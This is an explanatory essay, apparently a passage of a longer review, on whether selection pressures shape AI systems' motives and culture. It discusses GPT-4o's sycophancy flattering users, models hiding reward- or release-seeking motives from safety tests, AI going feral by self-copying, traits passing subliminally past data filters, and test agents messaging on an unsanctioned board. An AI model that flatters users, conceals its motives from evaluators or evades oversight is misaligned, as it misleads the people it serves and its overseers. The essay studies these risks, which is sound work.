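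Hendrycks finds some support in the history of AI. People could read the rules that early chess programs followed, but developers can't fully explain how today's neural networks reach their answers. Developers accepted this because the networks perform better.

His definition of selfishness is very broad, though. An AI that takes over a clerk's job counts as selfish even if it has no concept of clerks. By that standard a harmless accounting program could be selfish, so a world full of selfish AI systems needn't be dangerous. The danger comes from systems that deceive people or resist control, and selection favours those traits only where they give a system an advantage.

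### Selection with a breeder in charge

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that Hendrycks's conclusion follows. Dog breeding also meets these conditions, yet many breeds are now meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating. They argue that Hendrycks switches definitions, establishing selection in the minimal sense, which includes breeding, and then predicting the results of blind selection, which no one directs.

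The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree, and by this standard AI development is far from the textbook case. Companies borrow from rivals and replace whole designs at once. Most importantly, people choose among systems with some idea of what they will get. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich call AI domesticated because people still control its reproduction. They don't mean that it is safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select the AI systems that kill most effectively.

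Hendrycks considered the difference between natural and artificial selection and thought it unimportant here, because a manager who must pick the most competitive agent or go bankrupt has no real choice. The disagreement therefore depends on what customers, courts and regulators reward.

Boudry and Friederich point to the history of other risky technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and governments enforce it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and its makers understand it less well, but they see no reason why either difference would favour selfishness in particular.

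The comparison works best for failures that customers can see. A plane crash is public and kills the airline's own passengers. But users often can't tell whether an AI system has advised them honestly, and the system may harm people who never bought it.

An intelligent system might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is circular because it assumes the system is already selfish. For Darwinian selection to produce such a system, selfishness would have to increase slightly over many generations without the designers responding, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

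Barnyard grass is a problem for this reply, because farmers' weeding made it look like rice even though it has no motives. Developers who discard every model that fails a safety test could similarly end up with models that look safe, even if none started out selfish. But developers have better tools than the farmers, because they can change the test and examine a model's inner workings.

AI systems would go "feral" if they began copying themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be very dangerous, but they think highly intelligent systems might plan their own development and leave little to blind selection. Even so, a group of planners can produce something none of them planned, as Europe's witch-hunters did.

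### Selection among motives

In 2025 the AI safety writer Alex Mallen presented a "behavioral selection model", which applies the idea of selection to the many patterns of computation within a single network. These patterns influence what the network does, and training strengthens the ones that lead to rewarded behaviour. A trained network should therefore mostly contain patterns that helped cause their own strengthening.

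Models with very different motives can pass this test. A model that earns a reward whenever its code passes a set of checks might want the reward itself. It might instead want long-term power and write good code so that developers will release it. Or it might have a jumble of habits that happen to produce code that passes. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes after release. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends the worry about models that want reward to models that want other things closely tied to being selected.

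Developers' own tests then add a second filter. For example, developers can offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that seeks only reward will accept and reveal its motive, while a model that seeks release will refuse. Suppose that 100 trained models include five reward-seekers and five release-seekers, and that the test catches four of the reward-seekers and no other models. Discarding those four cuts the share with bad motives from 10 per cent to about 6. But five of the six remaining bad models are hiding their motives, up from half before the test.

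Mallen acknowledges that the model leaves out an important influence on an AI's motives, the AI's own reflection. He also thinks that an AI with largely harmless motives could develop dangerous ones while it is in use, after developers have finished their checks.

*Physics of RL* uses simplified models to study when reward-seeking emerges, and helps explain why training on varied tasks might favour a general motive over many specific ones. According to Anthropic's persona selection model (2026), a language model simulates a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves. If training mainly picks out and refines a character that the model learned from human writing, then human culture supplies the variants that training selects from.

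### The chatbot that flattered its users

Two of the candidates contributed to a well-documented mistake. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

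ChatGPT's users can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply. After an update made GPT‑4o sycophantic, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the update had added a reward signal based on these clicks, and that the changes had weakened the company's main reward signal.

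A small shift in the weights of such a mixture can reverse what training favours. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on clicks, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.8. Training favours the flattering reply once clicks count for more than 40 per cent of the total.

The faulty model still had to pass the developers' tests. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought it seemed slightly "off", but their instructions concerned tone and style and did not mention flattery. OpenAI also tested versions on real users to compare them, and went ahead because the results were favourable.

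User approval therefore acted as a selection criterion twice, in training and in the decision to release. OpenAI chose that criterion both times, but it did not choose flattery, which users' approval happened to favour. The case resembles the taste for sugar, where a measure no longer matched the thing it stood for. Users also complained about the flattery, so what they liked in the moment differed from what they thought of it afterwards.

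OpenAI had less control over events in August 2025. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August, users found that GPT-4o was gone. Many long-time users said the new model lacked GPT-4o's warmth and creativity, according to BTW Media's *GPT-4o returns after GPT-5 backlash but with conditions*. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had underestimated how much people cared about the things they liked in GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways (his post is reproduced in Digit Patrox's *ChatGPT-4o is coming back after massive GPT-5 backlash*, 2025).

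OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* adds that Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again. But its continued availability depended on continued demand, according to BTW Media.

This time OpenAI had not chosen the criterion. By OpenAI's own account GPT-5 was mostly the better model, but customers' attachment to the older one kept it available. Hendrycks had predicted that people would resist losing AI systems they had grown fond of, whether or not the systems encouraged the attachment. People also grew attached to other companies' models. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a funeral held less than two weeks earlier for one of Anthropic's Claude 3 models. The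 funeral ended with a ritual to bring the model back.

Keeping an old model available is not yet selection in the full sense, because the model passes nothing on. Its traits would have to reappear in later models because OpenAI or a rival copied what customers had missed. The episode also doesn't show that people wanted flattery, since OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months before. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, connects some of the anger with a different cause, the router, which decides which model answers each question.

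### What a faster process changes

Genetic selection could act against a harmful custom only once a generation and needed centuries to correct it, but OpenAI took three days to start withdrawing a chatbot that flattered users. Developers can also inspect a model, retrain it or stop using it, which genetic selection could not do to a human culture.

Developers' advantage depends on how often they check. If a bad trait starts in 1 per cent of a system's replies and at first doubles every week, developers who check monthly will find it in about 15 per cent of replies, and those who check quarterly will find it in nearly all of them. Developers also have to know what to look for. OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the flattery, which users noticed quickly because it was blatant. A slower change, such as a gradual tilt in political advice, might not provoke any complaints.

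A correction may also leave user approval as the criterion. OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is still approval measured later. Someone who depends on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for years, so this measure might not reveal the dependence.

Other processes continue without the developer. A company can filter its own training data, but it can't remove AI-written text from the web, where its rivals also collect training data. If it withdraws a model that customers love, a competitor can offer them something similar. OpenAI could replace the April update for everyone because it controlled the servers that ran it. A company that has published a model's parameters can't do this, because other people can keep copying and altering the model. By Boudry and Friederich's standard, the model is still domesticated as long as people decide which copies to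 make. But thousands of people would be deciding separately, much as apprentices choose recipes, and none of them could stop the process.

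## What happens when AI systems pass ideas to one another and to people?

People spread a published model by copying it. Models also spread ideas when they summarise a document, answer a question or write instructions for another model. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) argue that this will change variation, transmission and selection at the same time.

Machines add variation when they produce something new. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and it played one move that it estimated a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. Machines transmit culture when a student learns from a chatbot instead of a teacher. They also take part in selection. Recommendation software picks what people see, people reward some chatbot answers over others, and humans and machines compete as sources to learn from.

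Researchers can use this framework to decide where to look, but it doesn't explain any particular case. An idea can become common among models through selection or through attraction, in which models drift towards what they tend to say anyway. Accurate copying alone would leave every idea about as common as before, apart from chance changes.

*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, a 2026 review, describes the view of Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans that large models are more like markets, bureaucracies and the printing press than like intelligent agents. On this view, the models summarise and reorganise what people have written and lose some of it, so we should expect drift.

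### Retelling stories

Psychologists have long run experiments in which people pass a message from one to the next, as in the children's game of telephone. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, ran such experiments on ChatGPT. They asked the January 2023 version to shorten a story, then to shorten its own summary, for three steps in all. They ran five chains in each of five experiments, and each experiment used material from an earlier study of people.

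ChatGPT's summaries kept much the same kinds of details as people do. In a story about a girl flying to Australia, they kept more of the unpleasant details, such as a neighbour with a nasty cold, than of the pleasant ones, such as a move to business class. They mostly gave ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, a negative reading. The researchers estimated that the summaries kept social details, such as a student's affair with a professor, at a rate about 32 percentage points higher than other details. For warnings about a dangerous product, the estimated difference was about 52 points.

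Most of the change happened in the first summary, and the next two largely repeated it, so repeated summarizing added little. Acerbi and Stubbersfield think the bias came from the training text. People may pay attention to threats because ancestors who ignored them fared badly. ChatGPT has no such ancestors, but it learned from text in which people had already kept and repeated the kinds of content they find memorable.

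*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a paper on methods in this field, counts such preferences for content as a form of cultural selection. That is reasonable for the details of a story, since some reach the next version and others don't. But one model with fixed preferences made every choice, so the experiment mainly shows which details ChatGPT already tended to keep.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran much longer chains, of 50 steps each. Six models each passed on 20 texts by rephrasing them, taking inspiration from them or continuing them, depending on the task. The researchers ran every combination of model, text and task five times, for a total of 1,800 chains, and measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was at each step.

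To find out where the chains were heading, they fitted a straight line to the results:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

*I* and *s* are estimated from the data. If the same line describes each later set of 50 steps, the values approach *I*/(1 − *s*) whenever *s* is between −1 and 1. Perez and colleagues call this point the attractor, and 1 − *s* its strength. If *I* is 600 characters and *s* is 0.4, a text of 3,000 characters shrinks to 1,800 after 50 steps and 1,320 after 100, approaching 1,000. A text of 200 characters grows towards the same length.

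They found an attractor for every combination of model, task and measure, but almost any line with a slope below 1 counts as one. The differences between attractors are more informative. Toxicity fell quickly to almost nothing. The pull was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased one, so it increased with the models' freedom. GPT-3.5 and one of the Llama models made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini made them longer.

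Selection played no part in any of this, because each text had exactly one successor.

In these chains, unlike the earlier ones, the later steps mattered. Acerbi and Stubbersfield had asked for summaries, which can only remove things, whereas a model that continues a text adds to it at every step. In one condition, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first step but much more toxic after nine. A developer who compared the two models on single replies would have picked the more toxic one for a long chain.

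All these models are old by late-2026 standards, and the attractors differed from model to model, so the particular values are now mostly of historical interest.

### Strategies that survive a generation

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, added a step that removes the least successful agents. In their game, 12 copies of one model, each acting for itself, start with 10 units of a resource. They meet in random pairs, and one agent in each pair can give some of its units to the other, which receives twice as many. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but an agent does better in the short run by taking gifts and making none. A donor sees what the recipient gave last time, what the recipient's partner in that exchange gave the time before, and so on for up to three steps.

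After 12 rounds, the six richest agents go on to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the game starts again. It runs for ten generations in all.

Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, those built on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and those built on GPT-4o became less generous. Under one Claude strategy from the first generation, an agent starts by giving 40 per cent of its units, while under one from the tenth it starts by giving 62 per cent and follows detailed rules for giving less to stingy agents. In the corresponding GPT-4o strategies, the opening gift falls from 20 per cent to 6 per cent.

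Even the Claude agents failed to build up cooperation in two of five runs. In those two, the first generation gave 44 and 47 per cent on average, compared with 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the three successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that initial giving has to be above some threshold for cooperation to grow, although five runs are too few to locate one.

In another version, agents could give up some of their own units to destroy some of a recipient's. Claude's groups did somewhat better with this option. Gemini's did much worse, because their agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters, compared with fewer than one in a thousand for Claude's.

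This design includes selection, but selection may not explain the results. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. One model may tend to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them, and another less generous. Suppose 12 agents give 50 per cent on average, the six survivors give 52 per cent and the six newcomers give 56 per cent. The next generation then gives 54 per cent on average. Selection raised the average by 2 points by removing the less generous half, and rewriting raised it by another 2.

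Some selection probably happened. In Claude's best run, selection favoured generous agents in six generations, compared with only two in GPT-4o's best run. But Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they haven't ruled out a bias in the rewriting. They had also told the agents that the best-performing half would survive, so the agents could plan for it.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control, using a different task and a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Twenty agents answer arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. They differ only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each receives. Each agent starts with 1,000 units of money and earns 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer costs 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents pay 1 unit for every token (a word or part of one) they write.

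When an agent runs out of money, a new agent replaces it and gets a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. In the control, new agents replace two random agents each round and get reworded copies of randomly chosen prompts. The researchers ran each version ten times.

In the market where mistakes were expensive, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the market where words were expensive, the agents' answers shrank from an average of 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell to 10 per cent. One of the prompts that survived there began "You are a silent calculator". That market put no price on accuracy, but models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, so selecting for short answers also lowered accuracy.

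Agents in that market were under severe pressure. At the start, the average agent lost 209 units a round and could last about five rounds. By the end, it lost 60 units a round and could last about 17 rounds.

Accuracy also rose in the control, from 38 to 67 per cent, without any selection. With only ten runs this could be chance, but it suggests that Claude tends to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them. This tendency could explain part of the rise in the accuracy market, though probably less than half, because prompts there changed much less often, with an average of 0.74 new agents a round against two in the control. In the token market, selection was strong enough to lower accuracy despite this tendency.

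The agents never learned the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory, so none of them could have aimed at the result. This makes the experiment much better evidence of selection than the giving game. It doesn't show how common this kind of selection is in real markets, because the researchers built their market to meet Lewontin's conditions. Most customers who checked would also stop paying for a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten.

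### Words that a group settles on

A group can also select among ideas without anyone removing the unsuccessful ones. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 agents met in random pairs, and each named one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points. Otherwise, both lost 50. An agent could see the results of its last five meetings but wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole group was using a single letter within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents reached agreement about as quickly.

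The more agents use a letter, the more an agent gains by using it too, so selection here favours whatever is already common, as it does when people conform. That alone should leave the winner to luck, but some letters won far more often than others. Sometimes this was because agents preferred a letter from the start, as when they were given the whole alphabet and overwhelmingly chose A.

Agents built on Llama 3.1, choosing between Q and M, also came to prefer M, although they picked each about half the time on their first move. The preference appeared only after failures. An agent that had failed to match its partner with M and then with Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third move, agents were choosing M 56 per cent of the time, and M's lead grew in later meetings.

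So each agent did have a bias in how it reacted to a history, and selection in the group magnified that bias. A test of single agents with no history would have missed it.

The researchers then took groups that had settled on one letter and added agents that always used the other. Theory and earlier experiments with people suggest that a committed minority of about a quarter can overturn a convention. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent. It depended on the model and on whether the group had settled on the favoured letter, so researchers can't apply one model's figure to another.

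Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, dispute the whole interpretation. Researchers have studied this kind of game for years, so a model may have read about it in training and may converge because it already knows the outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the experimenters answer that a model that relied on memory instead of the play would converge on a predetermined letter. They add that a model can recognise a game and still take its instructions literally.

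The objection is strongest against the finding that the agents agreed at all, because a model could have learned that groups in this game converge without learning what they converge on. It does much less to explain why Llama 3.1 agents treat Q and M differently after the same two failures. A game that nobody has written about would be a better test.

### Traits hidden in numbers

Ideas usually spread by being stated, but a trait can pass between models through text that doesn't mention it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to show some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it continue lists of numbers. They then train a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", an example given in *Subliminal Learning is a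 LoRA Artifact* (2026).

The effect probably depends on the two models starting out the same. The instruction changes how the teacher computes everything, including which number comes next. Training then changes the student's parameters until it produces similar numbers. Because the student began as a near copy of the teacher, these changes also tend to make the rest of its behaviour more like the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different models.

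This is a case of copying, not of selection or drift towards a common form. Each student moves towards its own teacher, whatever the teacher's trait is. But it could weaken developers' control over selection. A developer who removes every mention of cats from the training data would still get a model that likes cats, because a filter cannot find the trait in the text.

The 2026 paper's title disputes how general the effect is. LoRA is a way of retraining a model that takes less computing power because it adds a small set of new parameters instead of adjusting all the old ones. If the effect comes from this method, ordinary training may not pass traits on this way. The question is harder to settle for the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its retraining service works.

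### What people take from machines

People have learned some things from machines and kept them. Brinkmann and colleagues report that professional Go players' decisions hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then got suddenly better after AlphaGo's victory. Some players copied its moves. Others began to play moves unlike those of AlphaGo or earlier players, so the program also led to new variation among people.

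Go suits selective copying because a player soon finds out whether a borrowed move works. Laboratory results are less encouraging. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution* describes an experiment in which people imitated a computer's strategy that was unintuitive but better than their own. The next people to learn the task dropped the strategy. In Mesoudi's terms, transformation towards what comes naturally outweighed selection for what works.

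A later experiment was more successful. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) reports that people can understand, pass on and preserve a machine's discovery under certain conditions. Among other things, the discovery must be fairly easy to learn, and learners must be able to see that it succeeds.

Many of the things chatbots tell people can't be tested this way. In September 2025, Adele Lopez's LessWrong post *The Rise of Parasitic AI* described chatbot personas that users seemed to be spreading. Typically, a user has long conversations with a chatbot, often GPT-4o, until it takes on a name, claims to have awakened and talks about spirals and hidden patterns. The user then posts texts online that other people can paste into their own chatbots to bring out a similar character. Lopez thought the attachment harmed some of these users.

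If this account is right, the personas spread much like the harmful habit that passes from person to person. Personas differ, and the posted texts pass them on, so a persona that prompts its users to post will appear in more chats than one that doesn't, even if nobody intends this.

The evidence, though, is a collection of public posts that one person found and interpreted. It includes only users who post, so it can't show how common the personas are or how many people tried the texts with no effect. It also can't show that the texts caused the personas, because thousands of people who ask the same model similar questions about consciousness may get similar answers without any contact with one another. When Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely in 2025, the conversations often drifted into spiritual themes, though no user had introduced them.

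Researchers could test whether attraction or selection better explains the personas' resemblance by pasting the posted texts into fresh chats and comparing the results with those from ordinary questions on the same subject. They could also check whether the most widely shared texts are the ones that best reproduce a persona. Until someone runs these tests, attraction explains the resemblance at least as well as selection does.

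Social networks for AI agents, such as Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, may not show how ideas spread without people, because people set up the agents and can tell them what to post. A popular post may therefore be a human idea. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 test agents, meant to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board.

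### A culture that needs fewer people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they could not run without them. An economy needed workers, a state needed soldiers and taxpayers, and a culture needed people to create, remember and repeat it. Until recently, a harmful idea could last only as long as living people repeated it, so an idea that ruined everyone who held it would eventually die out. The paper treats this dependence on people as a protection that they may be about to lose.

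As AI systems write more of what people read and choose more of what they see, ideas can spread with less help from people. Suppose that each year 30 per cent of an idea's holders drop out through ruin or exhaustion, and each holder wins over 0.2 new ones on average. The number of holders then shrinks by 10 per cent a year. If chatbots that repeat the idea win over another 0.2 people per holder, the number grows by 10 per cent a year instead, even though the idea is as bad for its holders as before.

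This could happen without any hostile AI system or sudden advance in ability. Kulveit and his co-authors expect the changes to reinforce one another. For example, firms that earn more from AI than from human workers could pay for persuasion that weakens demand for regulation, and a government that depends less on its citizens has less reason to resist.

The argument may overestimate how much protection human carriers provide. The belief in witches' sabbats needed people at every step and still spread through much of Europe, because a few persecutors telling the story were enough. Dependence on people rules out only ideas that destroy their holders faster than they gain new ones. Still, unlike laws and safety tests, this protection works even when nobody notices the harm.

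A more hopeful reply is that culture will keep suiting human tastes while people have money and votes, because companies still build what people pay for. Kulveit and his co-authors think people could lose economic and political influence at the same time as cultural influence. Even if people keep their influence, their immediate approval can favour something they later reject, as it did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

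People might also use trustworthy AI systems to notice what was happening and organise against it. This would help with changes that one group could reverse, but less where everyone is competing. A newspaper that refuses to use AI may lose its readers to one that does, even if its editor understands the problem.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. AI development depends on power grids, chip factories, investors and courts. If those decayed, progress in AI might stall long before people lost control of it.

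That objection is stronger against Kasirzadeh, who describes AI eroding economic and political systems, possibly until they collapse. In Kulveit's scenario, the institutions keep working but gradually stop serving people. For example, a chip factory that employs nobody can still make chips.
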